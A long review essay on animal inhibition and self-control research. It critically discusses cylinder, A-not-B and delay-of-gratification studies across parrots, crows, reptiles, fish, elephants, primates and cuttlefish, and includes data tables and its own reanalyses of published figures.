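Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues (2017), in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*, gave parrots the cylinder task. Large parrots have brains at least as big as those of ravens and their relatives, with neurons packed about as densely, and they rival crows and apes on many other cognitive tests. The team predicted that parrots would do as well as crows and apes on this task.

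The 38 parrots, from four species, did much worse than the crows. They were right in 45% of trials on average, while the three crow species had averaged 96%. The only parrot species in the 2014 experiment, the orange-winged amazon, had scored about 51%. Because the team made its prediction in advance, the prediction's failure should count for more than a correlation found in existing data.

Supporters of the neuron hypothesis could reply that the number of neurons in the region that supports inhibition matters more than the total. In mammals this region is the prefrontal cortex. Birds don't have one, but their nidopallium caudolaterale has a similar function. Kabadayi and colleagues suggest that parrots and crows may differ in the size of this region or in its number of neurons, though they had no measurements to check this. Boehly thinks that neuron numbers probably explain cylinder scores,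 but only within a group such as birds or mammals, because a bird's brain can do similar work with fewer neurons. With that limit, the hypothesis no longer explains why ravens match chimpanzees, which was its main attraction. The limit doesn't help to explain the parrots' results either, because they are being compared with crows, which are also birds.

The parrots may also have failed for reasons unrelated to inhibition. Parrots like to explore objects with their beaks, and under the 2014 rules any touch of the tube before the bird gets the food is an error. Kabadayi and colleagues went back to their videos, divided the tube into three zones and checked whether each bird had first touched the zone that held the food. They then rescored the trials, counting only touches towards the food as errors:

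| Species | Birds | Correct, any touch an error (%) | Correct, only touches towards food an error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great green macaw | 9 | 59 | 77 |
| Blue-throated macaw | 13 | 51 | 67 |
| African grey parrot | 8 | 34 | 35 |
| Blue-headed macaw | 8 | 33 | 36 |

Exploration explains part of the poor result in two of the four species and almost none of it in the other two. Even under the more generous scoring, the parrots averaged 57%, well below the crows' score under the strict rule.

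The African greys and blue-headed macaws, which did worst, were all about a year old. Human infants and baby rhesus monkeys go through a stage of reaching straight at transparent barriers, and young parrots may do the same. Age did not significantly predict scores across the whole sample, but this is weak evidence against that explanation. The two worst species included no older birds, so it is hard to separate the effects of age and species.

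The parrots also improved quickly. The great green macaws were almost perfect from about the sixth trial, and all their errors in the last five trials were touches away from the food. Such improvement makes a ten-trial average hard to interpret. A bird that fails the first four trials and then never fails again scores 60%, as does a bird that gives in to temptation on four trials spread across the ten. The first bird's score mostly reflects how quickly it learned how the task works.

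Marmoset experiments cited by Kabadayi and colleagues suggest that the task stops measuring inhibition once an animal has learned it. Depleting serotonin in the prefrontal cortex made marmosets worse at reaching around a clear barrier while they were learning the task, but not after they had learned it. In another study, marmosets' success depended partly on transferring the detour from an opaque barrier to a transparent one, which relied on a different brain region from inhibition. The crows' near-perfect scores could therefore reflect good inhibition, good transfer or both.

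### Understanding the tube and following the hand

The parrot researchers doubted that inexperience with clear surfaces explained their birds' failure, because the birds had spent two months doing tests through holes in a Plexiglas panel. An experiment with great tits, songbirds that weigh about 17 grams, casts doubt on that reasoning.

For *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* (2018), Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin caught wild great tits in southern Sweden and divided 33 of them into three equal groups. Two days before training started, they put a small transparent wall in the cages of one group, a transparent cylinder in the cages of another, and nothing in the cages of the third. The cylinder was empty and too narrow for the birds to put their heads in easily, but they could peck at it and find that its wall was solid.

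The birds with the flat wall did no better than those with nothing, and together these two groups scored 61%. The birds with the cylinder scored 80% and got the food in about 5 seconds on average, compared with 39 for the others. Two days near an empty tube therefore raised scores by 19 percentage points, slightly more than the gap between coyotes and wolves in the 2014 ranking. If parrots resemble great tits in this respect, two months of looking through a flat panel may have taught them little about a tube.

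Isaksson and colleagues argue that 80% is the right figure to compare with other species, because the crows had grown up with windows and pieces of plastic bottle. That is reasonable for the crows but less clearly right for the animals in the 2014 experiment, since the paper did not report how much experience they had with transparent objects.

The great tits' score is also less like an ape's than it looks. Only three of the eleven birds that knew the cylinder succeeded on their first attempt. The others hit the wall once or twice before they got it right, whereas a chimpanzee or raven that scores 100% never hits it. Most of the great tits gave in to the impulse at first and then learned very fast.

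Isaksson and colleagues put the great tit's brain at 0.42 or 0.44 cubic centimetres, about 3% of a raven's. But this figure, taken from earlier work by other researchers, covers only the telencephalon, while the figures for the other species cover the whole brain. If the great tit's whole brain were twice the size of its telencephalon, it would still be only about 6% of a raven's, so the contrast with crows and apes holds. The comparison with other small birds is less certain. Song sparrows, with a brain of 1.06 cubic centimetres, scored 26.5% in 2014, and we can't tell from the published figures whether the great tit's whole brain is much smaller than that.

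The size of the tube also affects scores. Bobrowicz and Osvath (2018), in *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation*, found that domestic cats matched apes and crows on large tubes but did worse on small ones. A species' place in the 2014 ranking could therefore depend partly on the size of its tube.

Training can also change scores on the A-not-B task. Jelbert and colleagues trained some New Caledonian crows to track food that a person moved, and trained others on an unrelated choice task that also involved inhibition. The birds trained to track food were more likely to pass the A-not-B test. Loyant and colleagues note that these birds performed about as well as non-human primates had. The training improved their scores by teaching them to watch the food, and there is no reason to think it made them more restrained.

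Dunbar and Shultz note that the birds in the 2014 experiment did no better than chance on A-not-B, and conclude from this and similar results that only monkeys and apes can inhibit prepotent responses. But a bird that has lost track of the food will also perform at chance, however good its inhibition, which weakens the argument from A-not-B.

Differences in memory could have a similar effect on A-not-B scores. Boehly hid food behind one of two screens and tossed the animal another piece while it was on its way to the screens. Ravens still went to the correct screen almost every time. Emus, chickens and alligators made more mistakes than without the interruption. Ring doves chose at random, though they were young and easily distracted.

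### Alligators, tortoises and lizards

Alligators provide some of the clearest evidence of a real failure to inhibit. Boehly describes an unpublished study by his research group in which six alligators had to go around a barrier to reach food they could see. They succeeded without touching the barrier in 5 of 120 trials when it was clear and in 19 of 120 when it was wire mesh. Emus, rheas, tinamous and junglefowl did better with both barriers. In failed trials, the alligators touched the clear barrier about 11 times on average, and the birds about 5.

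Alligators can see wire mesh, so trouble with transparency can't easily explain why they failed 84% of those trials. Boehly then put a small opaque screen in front of the food while keeping the clear barrier in place. The alligators now had to remember where the food was, which should have made the task harder, but they were better at going around the barrier. The sight of the food had probably kept them pressing forward. The screen may also have helped by giving them a visible obstacle to steer around, which could be tested with an equally visible screen that leaves the food in view. Even so, the comparison comes close to the matching task without temptation that the 2014 experiment lacked, though only alligators took part.

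The alligator results also allow a rough test of whether brain volume or neuron number better predicts performance. An alligator has a larger brain than a junglefowl but should have fewer neurons in its telencephalon, judging by the Nile crocodile, the only crocodilian with published counts. The junglefowl did better, as expected if neuron number is the better predictor. But alligators and junglefowl differ in many other ways, including body temperature and the size of the nidopallium caudolaterale, so this comparison alone can't show which measure predicts better.

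In another test, Boehly offered alligators, emus and chickens a choice between a preferred food further away and a less preferred one nearby. This is closer to self-control in Beran's sense, because the animal has to accept more effort for a better reward. All three species were able to choose the better food, with no significant difference between them. An animal can therefore be very bad at stopping a movement towards visible food and still pass up nearby food for something better.

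Santacà and colleagues gave the cylinder task to 24 Hermann's tortoises and 8 bearded dragons, an Australian lizard. Over the first ten trials, the lizards were right 31% of the time and the tortoises 22%, among the lowest scores on record. After twenty trials over four days, most individuals of both species still averaged below 50%.

The low scores fit the brain-size and neuron hypotheses, since reptiles have small brains with few neurons. But the difference between the two species, which was statistically significant over all twenty trials, doesn't fit them. If the species' brains differ at all, Santacà and colleagues expect the tortoises to have the advantage. They suggest diet could be responsible, because the tortoise eats almost only plants while the lizard also eats insects and sometimes small vertebrates. With only two species, almost any other difference between them could explain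 the result as well as diet does.

A tortoise may also fail the task for reasons other than poor inhibition. In the wild, tortoises tend to push through vegetation, and when they meet a step they keep using force instead of looking for a way around. Pushing against a clear wall may be how a tortoise deals with obstacles. None of the animals had done a task with a transparent obstacle before. They also hadn't gone without food, so they may have been less motivated than a hungry mammal. Santacà and colleagues describe their procedure as the same one used on mammals and birds, but their tubes were big enough for the animal's whole body, which the 2014 team had deliberately avoided.

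In both species, animals that usually entered the cylinder by the same end were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.90 in the lizards and 0.41 in the tortoises. An animal with a favourite side doesn't have to decide which way to go, and Santacà and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the detour easier without involving inhibition. The cylinder has two equally good openings, so an animal may score badly because it is indecisive rather than impulsive.

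### Fish

Guppies have far smaller brains than any of the animals above, yet they score about 50% on the cylinder task. Zebra finches and orange-winged amazons scored about the same in 2014, and scrub jays and the three crows scored much higher, so Santacà and colleagues overstate the result when they write that it is higher than almost all bird species. But guppies did clearly better than sparrows, tortoises and bearded dragons, the opposite of what brain size predicts.

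Inexperience with transparency may be less of a problem for guppies than for great tits. Santacà and colleagues cite an experiment that raised guppies with or without clear obstacles they could swim around, and both groups later did equally well.

Santacà and colleagues treat teleosts, the group of bony fish that includes guppies, as a special case. The ancestors of these fish duplicated their entire genome after splitting from the lineage that led to land vertebrates, and the spare genes may have allowed unusual brains to evolve. The researchers think this exception could help refine the link between inhibition and brain size, which may still hold among reptiles, birds and mammals. It might, but researchers have already had to fit separate lines for birds and mammals, and parrots don't fit the version based on neurons. If every group that doesn't fit gets its own explanation, brain size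 predicts very little about an untested species.

Much of this argument depends on one small, easily kept species of fish. Many laboratories are collaborating to test more species. *ManyFishes* (Prétôt, Agrillo and colleagues, 2025) describes their cylinder study of 444 fish from 22 species. By December 2025, they had finished collecting data and were starting the analysis, but they do not appear to have published results since.

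The ManyFishes procedure addresses the problem found with the great tits by giving all the fish the same experience of the apparatus before testing. Each fish has two days to explore the cylinder, then a series of trials in which it must swim in and out. But a fish that has swum through the tube many times may enter through the open end out of habit, with little temptation left to resist. The group plans to look at how scores change from trial to trial, which should help show whether this happens. The group chose species largely by what the laboratories had available, so the sample may not include the contrasts in brain size or ecology that would best separate the explanations.

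### Elephants

After Asian elephants did poorly on the A-not-B test in 2014, Hope and colleagues tested 16 Asian elephants, aged 4 to 60, at the National Elephant Institute in Thailand, using a task that did not depend on watching a human hand. Each elephant first learned to reach its trunk over or under an opaque box to get food through the one open side. It then faced a transparent box with five small holes in the front, so that both the sight and smell of the food would draw the trunk forward.

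The transparent box didn't slow the elephants down. After first touching the box, they took an average of 1.5 seconds to find the opening on the last opaque trial and 1.2 seconds on the first transparent one, a difference well within chance. Hope and colleagues think the elephants were more likely repeating a movement they had just learned, and were never much tempted by the box, though excellent inhibition could also explain the result. If the elephants had no impulse to resist, the test didn't measure how well they resist impulses.

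A second experiment did produce a delay. After four trials with the opening on one side, the researchers turned the box so that the opening was on another side. The average time to enter rose from 2.2 seconds to 8.2, then fell again over the next few trials. Hope and colleagues interpret the delay as the result of a habit that the elephants had to suppress, and the quick recovery as evidence of strong inhibition. Older elephants were slower after a change, even after accounting for their speed on the previous trial.

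But an elephant with no habit would also need time to find an opening that had moved. The elephants rarely located it from a distance. They reached directly into it in only 8 of the 208 trials in which it had moved since the previous trial, and otherwise had to feel their way around the box. The 8.2 seconds therefore include both any time spent on the old side and the time spent searching for the new opening. Counting how often the trunk went to the old side first, and timing how long it stayed there, would separate the two.

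Hope and colleagues say their results agree with the general link between brain size and inhibition. The elephants did better than the 2014 result suggested. But the new experiment measured seconds instead of the percentage of correct trials, and no other species has taken exactly this test, so it can't show whether elephants are more restrained than apes, crows or any other animal with a smaller brain.

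## How long animals wait for a better reward

In most of the experiments described so far, an animal had to stop a movement that didn't get it the reward. In a waiting experiment, the animal chooses between a reward now and a better one later. These experiments come closest to what Beran means by self-control, and species rank differently in them than in the cylinder task.

### Three designs

In a delay-choice experiment, the animal picks one of two rewards at the start of each trial and the experimenter removes the other. The animal has to resist the smaller reward only once, because it can't change its choice.

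In an exchange experiment, the animal waits for a better food while holding one it could eat at any time. *Familiarity with the experimenter influences the performance of Common ravens* describes a simple version. The experimenter shows a raven a piece of bread and a piece of cheese, gives it the bread and closes her hand. Two seconds later she opens the hand, and if the raven gives back the bread, it gets the cheese. To measure patience, researchers lengthen the delay until the animal eats what it is holding.

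In an accumulation experiment, food piles up within the animal's reach, one piece every few seconds. Each piece makes the pile more tempting, but the trial ends when the animal takes the food.

*Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* (Miller, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019) groups exchange and accumulation tasks together as "delay maintenance", because the animal has to stick to its decision to wait. Sticking to the decision seems to be harder than making it, since capuchins tolerated considerably longer delays in delay-choice experiments than in delay-maintenance ones.

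Scores from the accumulation task are especially hard to compare because the time between items doesn't show how long an animal waited in total. Miller and colleagues list a maximum of 320 seconds between items for ravens and 17 seconds for chimpanzees, but the chimpanzees sat through 36 items, so they waited about ten minutes in all.

### The discount formula

Psychologists describe the loss of value over a delay as discounting, and often use a hyperbolic formula:

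V = A / (1 + kD)

A is the amount of the reward, D is the delay, and V is what the delayed reward is worth to the animal now. k is the discount rate, which is higher in less patient animals. An immediate reward has a delay of zero, so it is worth its full amount.

Suppose a chimpanzee is indifferent between two grape halves now and six after 122.6 seconds. The two options then have equal value, so 2 = 6 / (1 + 122.6k), which gives a discount rate k of about 0.0163 per second. We can use this rate to predict other choices. After a one-minute delay, six halves are worth 6 / (1 + 0.0163 × 60), or about 3, so the chimpanzee should wait. After five minutes they are worth only about 1, so it should take the two halves now.

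The main alternative to the hyperbolic formula is exponential discounting, in which a reward loses the same share of its value with each unit of time. The two formulas differ on whether preferences can reverse. *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* notes that many people prefer $50 now to $100 in six months, but also prefer $100 in a year to $50 in six months. Under the hyperbolic formula with a k of 0.25 per month, the $100 in the first choice is worth $40, less than the immediate $50. In the second choice, the $100 is worth $25 and the $50 is worth $20. Exponential discounting can't produce this reversal, because adding six months to both delays reduces both values by the same proportion.

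### Thirteen primates

Stevens (2014), in *Evolutionary pressures on primate intertemporal choice*, collected indifference points for 13 primate species from published delay-choice experiments. In all of them the later reward was about three times the earlier one, usually six pieces of food against two. Beran thought this study a better guide to the evolution of self-control than the 36-species experiment, and Dunbar and Shultz reused its data in 2025. Stevens's supplementary data include these averages:

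| Species | Indifference point (s) | Body mass (kg) | Brain volume (cm³) | Group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 122.6 | 39.3 | 367.6 | 48.0 |
| Black-handed spider monkey | 76.0 | 7.4 | 107.3 | 10.2 |
| Bonobo | 74.4 | 36.6 | 344.3 | 54.6 |
| Brown capuchin | 55.6 | 3.2 | 66.4 | 15.6 |
| Orangutan | 49.6 | 54.4 | 379.8 | 1.9 |
| Gorilla | 44.0 | 145.3 | 501.5 | 9.7 |
| Long-tailed macaque | 26.4 | 4.9 | 64.4 | 31.2 |
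| Rhesus macaque | 19.3 | 6.6 | 88.3 | 27.0 |
| Black-and-white ruffed lemur | 17.9 | 3.5 | 32.1 | 5.3 |
| Red ruffed lemur | 16.6 | 3.3 | 31.1 | 9.5 |
| Black lemur | 14.8 | 2.3 | 25.4 | 8.2 |
| Common marmoset | 14.4 | 0.3 | 7.2 | 9.2 |
| Cotton-top tamarin | 7.9 | 0.4 | 9.7 | 6.4 |

Body mass, absolute brain size, lifespan and home range were so closely correlated (0.91 to 0.98) that Stevens could not separate their effects. He combined them into one score by principal component analysis, and this score correlated with waiting time at 0.85. In a phylogenetic regression that also included relative brain size and group size, the score significantly predicted waiting time, but the other two did not. He did not test diet.

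The study therefore doesn't show whether brain size or body size matters. When each trait was considered separately, lifespan had the highest correlation with waiting time (0.89), followed by absolute brain size and home range (both 0.84) and body mass (0.75), but with only 13 species these differences are too small to be conclusive. Stevens leaned towards metabolism as the explanation, as in the body-size hypothesis, but lacked consistent metabolic data to test this. He doubted that lifespan was the cause, since the animals waited for seconds but live for decades.

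The result for group size depends partly on the orangutan, which lives almost alone but waits fairly long. Leaving it out raises the correlation between group size and waiting from 0.40 to 0.64. Even then, group size was not significant in the phylogenetic regression (P = 0.16).

The null result for relative brain size probably comes from an error in the data. Stevens measured relative brain size by residuals, so species with similar body and brain sizes should have similar residuals. Chimpanzees and bonobos are similar in both, yet the supplement lists residuals of −0.11 and 0.35. Capuchins and red ruffed lemurs have nearly the same listed residual, even though capuchins have brains twice as big in bodies of about the same weight. The residuals seem to be matched to the wrong species. The listed values reproduce the paper's published correlation of −0.06 between relative brain size and waiting,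 which suggests the mistake affected the analysis as well as the table.

Recalculating the residuals from the body masses and brain volumes in the same table gives a very different result. Their correlation with waiting is about 0.5 with an ordinary regression line fitted to the 13 species, and about 0.7 with the slightly shallower line implied by the listed residuals. A correlation across 13 species has to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant, and neither figure accounts for common descent, so this is weak evidence that relative brain size is related to waiting. But it removes the reason for thinking the two are unrelated. Stevens did report similar results with a ratio of brain to body size, but that ratio is a poor check because it varies a lot with body size.

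Gorillas have the largest brains of the species in the table but wait only about a third as long as chimpanzees, which is evidence against absolute brain size as the explanation for how long animals wait. Marmosets have smaller brains and bodies than tamarins but wait almost twice as long. Stevens attributes this difference to foraging, since marmosets gnaw bark and wait for the sap to ooze out, while tamarins snatch insects.

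Delay-choice tasks may also underestimate how patient animals are. Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, gave four rhesus monkeys a standard delay-choice task mixed with one in which they decided when to leave a food patch that was running out. The monkeys were significantly more patient in the patch task, and their discount rates from the choice task were poor predictors of their behaviour in the patch task. Carter, Pedersen and McCullough (2015), in *Reassessing intertemporal choice*, found that people also made better decisions when the options resembled foraging. The rhesus macaque might therefore rank low in the table mainly because of the task used to test it.

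### Chimpanzees, bonobos and people

The ape figures at the top of Stevens's list come from *The Evolutionary Origins of Human Patience* (Rosati, Stevens and colleagues, 2007). The researchers gave five chimpanzees and five bonobos a choice between two grape halves now and six later, and adjusted the delay until each ape was indifferent. Chimpanzees waited 122.6 seconds on average and bonobos 74.4. The samples were small, but *Chimpanzees and Bonobos Exhibit Emotional Responses to Decision Outcomes* later found a difference in the same direction among 38 apes. With a two-minute delay, chimpanzees chose the larger reward in 54.5% of trials and bonobos in 47.3%.

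Rosati and colleagues then compared chimpanzees with people. Both species chose between two pieces of food now and six after two minutes. The people picked a snack they liked, such as raisins, peanuts or M&M's, and waited through the delays. In a control condition, both the two pieces and the six were available immediately.

| Condition | Chimpanzees choosing the larger reward (%) | People choosing the larger reward (%) |
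|---|---|---|
| Food, no delay | 88.9 | 77.5 |
| Food, two-minute delay | 71.7 | 19.2 |
| Money, two-minute delay | – | 56.7 |

The chimpanzee figures come from each animal's first test session. The delay condition included ten chimpanzees and the control included nine. Each condition also included 20 people.

People were much less willing than chimpanzees to wait for food. But Rosati and colleagues also offered another 20 people a choice between 20 cents now and 60 cents after two minutes. This group waited almost three times as often as the people offered food. Eight of the 20 waited on every trial, which nobody had done for food. The delay was the same for both groups, so boredom alone can't explain why people refused to wait for snacks.

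The gap widened when the team asked all 60 participants hypothetical questions about larger sums, such as whether they would prefer $31 today or $59 in 150 days. The average discount rate was 0.0116 per day. At that rate, $20 now is worth the same as $60 after D days when 20 = 60 / (1 + 0.0116D), which gives a D of about 172. Their answers imply that the same people who would not wait two minutes for four more peanuts would wait almost six months for an extra $40.

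Rosati and colleagues conclude that people are less patient than chimpanzees in some contexts. People did choose less patiently, but this needn't mean that they discount food more steeply. In the formula, six pieces are worth three times as much as two. If the larger reward is instead worth m times the smaller one, the indifference point is (m − 1) / k. At the same discount rate, someone who values six M&M's at only 1.5 times the value of two will wait a quarter as long as someone who values them at three times as much. The control condition shows that people usually preferred six pieces, but not how strongly. They took the smaller amount in more than a fifth of trials even when the larger one didn't require a longer wait, which suggests that many of them didn't care much about the extra food.

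The chimpanzees may have wanted the grapes more than the people wanted their rewards. Rosati and colleagues point out that neither species had gone hungry and both could get food elsewhere, but that doesn't make the rewards equally valuable. A person's two minutes may also be worth more than a chimpanzee's. Waiting two minutes earned people 40 cents, or $12 an hour, when the reward was money, and four peanuts when it was food.

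So the most capable species was the least patient in this comparison, though its members could certainly have waited. Greater capability may make an agent better at waiting without making it wait more often, because whether it waits also depends on how much it values the reward. An experiment that records only choices can't separate the ability to wait from the value placed on the reward. In any ranking of species by waiting time, including Stevens's, a species may therefore score low because it cares little for the food on offer.

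### Parrots, crows and cockatoos

Birds can wait a long time for better food. *Intra- and interspecific variation in self-control capacities of parrots* (Brucks, Petelle and colleagues, 2021) lists the longest delays from earlier exchange experiments. Carrion crows waited up to 640 seconds, while ravens and kea (a New Zealand parrot) waited up to 160. Goffin's cockatoos waited up to 80 seconds for better food but only 20 for more of the same food. Chimpanzees waited up to 480 seconds and long-tailed macaques up to 600.

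These records were set by individuals, so they are poor evidence of how long a species typically waits. Miller and colleagues warn that such figures usually come from a few animals that waited in a small number of trials, and that many studies tested only a handful of animals. A larger sample is also more likely to include one exceptionally patient animal. The macaques' record is longer than the chimpanzees', but in delay choice the average chimpanzee waited more than four times as long as the average long-tailed macaque.

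Miller and colleagues suggest comparing species by how often they succeed at a short delay that every animal attempts. When the wait was two seconds, chimpanzees exchanged more reliably than the birds, even though the experimenters offered the chimpanzees more food rather than better food. Crows were almost 15 times as likely to exchange for better food as for more food. A crow may refuse a larger amount because a small piece is easier to carry off and hide, rather than because it is impatient.

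Brucks and colleagues wanted a test that needed less training, so they put the food on a rotating tray. A sunflower seed came within the parrot's reach after five seconds and stayed there while a piece of walnut, which the birds preferred, moved slowly towards the bird. Taking the seed ended the trial. The delay between the seed and the walnut began at 5 seconds and could rise in steps to 60. To move up a step, a bird had to wait for the walnut in at least four of ten trials in two consecutive sessions.

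| Species | Birds | Mean longest delay (s) | Longest delay by any bird (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| African grey parrot | 8 | 29.4 | 50 |
| Great green macaw | 8 | 20.0 | 30 |
| Blue-headed macaw | 6 | 11.7 | 20 |
| Blue-throated macaw | 6 | 8.3 | 30 |

When the walnut came first, the parrots almost always took it at once, and when both items were seeds, they usually took the first, so they were not just following a rule to take whatever came second. But the criterion was lenient, because a bird could get credit for waiting 30 seconds even if it gave in on up to 60% of the trials.

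African greys waited longest, although they had been among the worst of the same four species on the cylinder task. This supports Beran's view that stopping a movement and waiting for a reward are different abilities. Age may explain part of the contrast, because the greys were about a year old in the cylinder study and the birds in the tray experiment were 5 to 13. The blue-headed macaws had been just as young in the cylinder study, though, and as adults they still waited less than half as long as the greys.

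Other experiments with African greys show how much the method matters. Three greys in an accumulation experiment could not wait more than a few seconds. Another grey, tested alone, waited 15 minutes in an exchange experiment, but it had learned the spoken command "wait" and heard it during the test. This is one of the few waiting experiments in which the animal may have been respecting a limit set by someone else. It's hard to be sure, because the parrot also got better food for obeying.

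The presence of other animals can also affect waiting. *Social influences on delayed gratification in New Caledonian crows and Eurasian jays* reports that the jays chose differently when alone than when near another bird, while the crows kept waiting in every condition, even with a competitor present. Waiting times measured in isolation may therefore not predict well how some species behave around others.

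### Cuttlefish

Cuttlefish are molluscs, and their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago. In *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* (2021), Alexandra Schnell and her colleagues tested whether cuttlefish could wait for better food. Each animal could eat a piece of raw prawn immediately or wait for a live shrimp, which it preferred. The researchers lengthened the delay in steps of ten seconds. The University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub-standard snacks* reports a longest delay of 130 seconds and a sample of six animals. Two more cuttlefish refused to take part.

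A cuttlefish might leave the prawn alone because it isn't hungry or is slow to attack. To test this, the team ran a control in which the shrimp was visible but never became available (also described in Smithsonian magazine's *Cuttlefish Show Impressive Ability to Exert Self-Control*). The cuttlefish then ate the prawn instead of waiting. They evidently wanted the prawn, and held back only when waiting would get them the shrimp.

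The cuttlefish's 130 seconds and the chimpanzees' 122.6 seconds don't show that the two species are equally patient, because the figures measure different things. The first is the longest delay any cuttlefish tolerated for better food, while the second is an average indifference point for more food. The cuttlefish study concludes only that cuttlefish tolerate delays comparable to those of some large-brained vertebrates.

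Even so, the experiment is strong evidence against the idea that an animal needs a large brain or a complex social life to wait for more than a minute. A cuttlefish's brain is big for an invertebrate but tiny compared with an ape's, and cuttlefish don't live in stable groups. One clear exception is enough to refute a claim about what waiting requires, but not a claim about averages, so brain size might still predict waiting among primates. Dunbar and Shultz could also be right that group living favoured patience in monkeys, but something else must have favoured it in cuttlefish.

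Schnell suggests in The Conversation's *Clever cuttlefish show advanced self-control, like chimps and crows* that cuttlefish can wait because of how they hunt. They spend long periods motionless and camouflaged, then come out briefly to feed, when predators can see them. An animal that holds out for better prey gets more from each dangerous outing. Stevens made a similar point in 2014 about praying mantises, which wait several minutes for prey to wander past. Cuttlefish are also evidence against lifespan as a general explanation, since they rarely live beyond two years. They fit the metabolic explanation better, because a cold-blooded animal uses less energy than a mammal of the same size and can wait longer to eat.

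No other laboratory appears to have repeated the cuttlefish experiment, and six animals are too few to show how patient the species typically is. Researchers have begun giving waiting tests to fish, though *Inhibitory control in teleost fish* notes that the training is complex and the task somewhat unnatural for them. Fish would be a good way to test Schnell's explanation, because many families include both ambush hunters and species that chase prey. If she is right, the ambush hunters should wait longer than prey-chasing relatives with brains of the same size.

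## Comparisons of social living, diet and habitat

Amici and colleagues chose their seven primate species in 2008 to test whether fission-fusion goes with better inhibition. Chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and spider monkeys often split up and regroup, while gorillas, capuchins and long-tailed macaques live in more cohesive groups. Besides the swing door, A-not-B, middle cup and delay-choice tasks, the animals took a Plexiglas-hole task. For six trials, food lay behind one of two holes in a clear panel. On the seventh it lay between the holes, so an animal that reached straight for it hit the panel. The researchers ranked the species on each task and averaged the five ranks:

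| Species | Mean rank | A-not-B (%) | Middle cup (%) | Plexiglas hole (%) | Swing door (%) | Indifference point (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 2.2 | 100 | 56.3 | 93.8 | 10.0 | 124 |
| Orangutan | 2.4 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 100 | 38.6 | 50 |
| Bonobo | 3.3 | 100 | 75.0 | 87.5 | 0 | 74 |
| Spider monkey | 3.7 | 93.3 | 79.4 | 66.7 | 0 | 76 |
| Gorilla | 4.6 | 100 | 21.4 | 41.7 | 8.3 | 44 |
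| Capuchin | 5.7 | 79.0 | 34.2 | 78.1 | 0 | 22 |
| Long-tailed macaque | 6.1 | 75.0 | 45.8 | 4.2 | 0 | 24 |

The four fission-fusion species took the first four places. A random ranking of seven species would produce that result one time in 35, but three of the four are great apes, so the evidence is weaker than this figure suggests. In the three matched pairs, the fission-fusion species did better in 11 of 15 comparisons, worse in two and equally well in two. However, all three pairs would favour the fission-fusion species by chance one time in eight.

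Housing and experience don't seem to explain the result. All the apes lived in the same centre, and the spider monkeys outscored the other monkeys although they were the only ones that had never taken part in an experiment. Diet is harder to rule out. Amici and colleagues rejected it as an explanation because fruit-eating capuchins scored lower than leaf-eating gorillas, but the overall difference between those two species was not significant.

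### Holding back when a rival is present

None of the five tasks involved another animal. Amici, Call and colleagues (2018), in *Social inhibition and behavioural flexibility when the context changes*, tested all the same species, except the macaques, with a partner in the next room. The subject could pull one of two platforms towards itself, one carrying a large grape and the other a small one. In the critical trials, the large grape would roll into a bowl that only the partner could reach, so the subject had to choose the small grape to get anything.

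Orangutans did best, followed by chimpanzees, bonobos, spider monkeys, gorillas and capuchins. This matches the 2008 ranking, except that the top two are swapped. The only statistically significant differences were that capuchins did worse than orangutans and chimpanzees. With four to eight animals per species, one or two unusual individuals could change the ranking.

Some animals also held back when they had no reason to. In control trials the partner couldn't reach either bowl, so the subject should have taken the large grape. Orangutans, spider monkeys and gorillas did so at least 96% of the time, but capuchins did so only 86% of the time and bonobos 76%. In sessions where capuchins and bonobos had mostly chosen correctly in the critical trials, their figures fell to 66% and 70%. They seem to have learned to avoid the large grape in a certain position, whether or not the partner could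 reach a bowl.

An animal that holds back in this test is serving its own goal, even though the test is called social. The partner matters only because it makes the large grape unobtainable, and nothing in the experiment required the subject to respect the partner's claim to the food.

Other social tests give the fission-fusion hypothesis mixed support. Amici and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which spider monkeys, capuchins and long-tailed macaques all left food alone while a dominant animal was near, but spider monkeys were better at taking the food once the dominant had gone. Reddy and colleagues offered five lemur species a choice between a small reward from a generous person and a larger one from a person who would not hand it over. The species did equally well, although they differed in social life and ecology.

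### Dunbar and Shultz's reanalysis

Dunbar and Shultz also favour a social explanation, but they think cohesive groups demand the most restraint. As evidence that cohesion is difficult, they use data on 26 baboon populations, in which groups were more likely to fragment if they were larger or travelled further in a day (rank correlations of 0.64 and 0.66). The data don't show that baboons are more restrained in groups that are harder to hold together.

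The two versions of the social hypothesis can lead to opposite predictions. Dunbar and Shultz suggest that elephants may fail the A-not-B task because they live in fission-fusion societies and don't have to keep a large group together. Amici and colleagues had listed elephants among the animals that should do well because they live in fission-fusion societies.

Dunbar and Shultz first asked whether Amici and colleagues' five tasks measure one ability. They used factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden variables that would explain why scores on several tasks rise and fall together. A task's loading is its correlation with such a factor. A-not-B and delay choice loaded on one factor (0.81 and 0.91), while the middle cup, Plexiglas hole and swing door loaded on another (0.64 to 0.69). Dunbar and Shultz call the first two inhibition tasks and the other three detour tasks, which they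 think mainly test whether an animal understands physical causes.

The swing door plausibly tests causal understanding, but the statistical case for two clusters is weak. In the averages in the table above, A-not-B and delay choice correlate at 0.73, just below the 0.75 or so needed for significance with seven species. The three detour tasks correlate at only 0.37 to 0.53. Scores on the Plexiglas hole correlate as strongly with waiting (0.54), which belongs to the other cluster, as with either of the other detour tasks. Four of the seven species scored zero on the swing door, so its correlations depend heavily on the orangutans.

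The A-not-B task is an especially poor basis for a cluster. The factor analysis used scores from a single trial per animal, and Amici and colleagues found no significant difference between the seven species on that trial (P = 0.52). When they gave the three monkey species 18 trials each, a modest difference appeared, with spider monkeys at 92%, capuchins at 85% and macaques at 80%.

The clusters also don't match the results of the 2014 experiment well. Amici and colleagues' inhibition scores are based on two tasks, one of which is the A-not-B test, yet they correlate at only 0.39 with the 2014 A-not-B scores. The detour scores correlate with those same 2014 scores at 0.58. Neither correlation is significant, but if the clusters were real, the first should be higher.

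### How group size came to matter

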